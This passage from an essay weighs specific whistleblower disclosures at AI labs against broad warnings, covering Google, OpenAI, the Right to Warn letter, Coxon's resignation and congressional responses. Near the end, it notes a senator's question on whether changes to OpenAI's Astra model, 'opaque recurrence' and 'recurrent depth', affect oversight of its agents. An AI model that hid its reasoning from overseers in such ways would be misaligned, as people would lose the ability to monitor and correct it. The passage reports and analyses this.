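Raising a specific concern does not ensure that a company will act on it. Turner's 25-page proposal was the most detailed from any of these insiders, but Google signed the Pentagon agreement without adopting it. Aschenbrenner and Saunders each described a security weakness that OpenAI could have fixed, but no public evidence connects OpenAI's later security measures to either man.

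Broad warnings have mostly drawn attention. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter accused companies of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories said confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, which was part of the letter's point. Still, a company can hardly investigate or correct a problem that nobody has described.

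Readers may also mistake a broad warning for a disclosure. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said in its headline that Coxon had quit in alarm at "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", although his posts described no specific incident.

Some evidence suggests that broad warnings can have effects. In 2024 OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee soon after Leike and Ilya Sutskever left, and VentureBeat described this as an attempt to address the concerns their departures had raised. Many of the committee's members already sat on OpenAI's board, so it had little independence. The News International credited Coxon's resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill. That probably overstates the resignation's effect, because work on AI legislation had already begun.

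Even in Congress, a specific fault can be easier to act on than a broad worry. When Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, his office cited OpenAI's exit agreements, which legislators could read and object to clause by clause. The worry that AI is becoming harder to oversee is much broader, but in September 2026 Blumenthal asked OpenAI a question about part of it that the company could answer. He asked how it had assessed whether two technical changes to its Astra model, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight of its agents.

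It is too early to say whether broad warnings work. Coxon wanted governments to restrain a whole industry, which takes far longer than blocking a phrase, and only three months had passed by December. His influence will also be harder to measure than Jones's.
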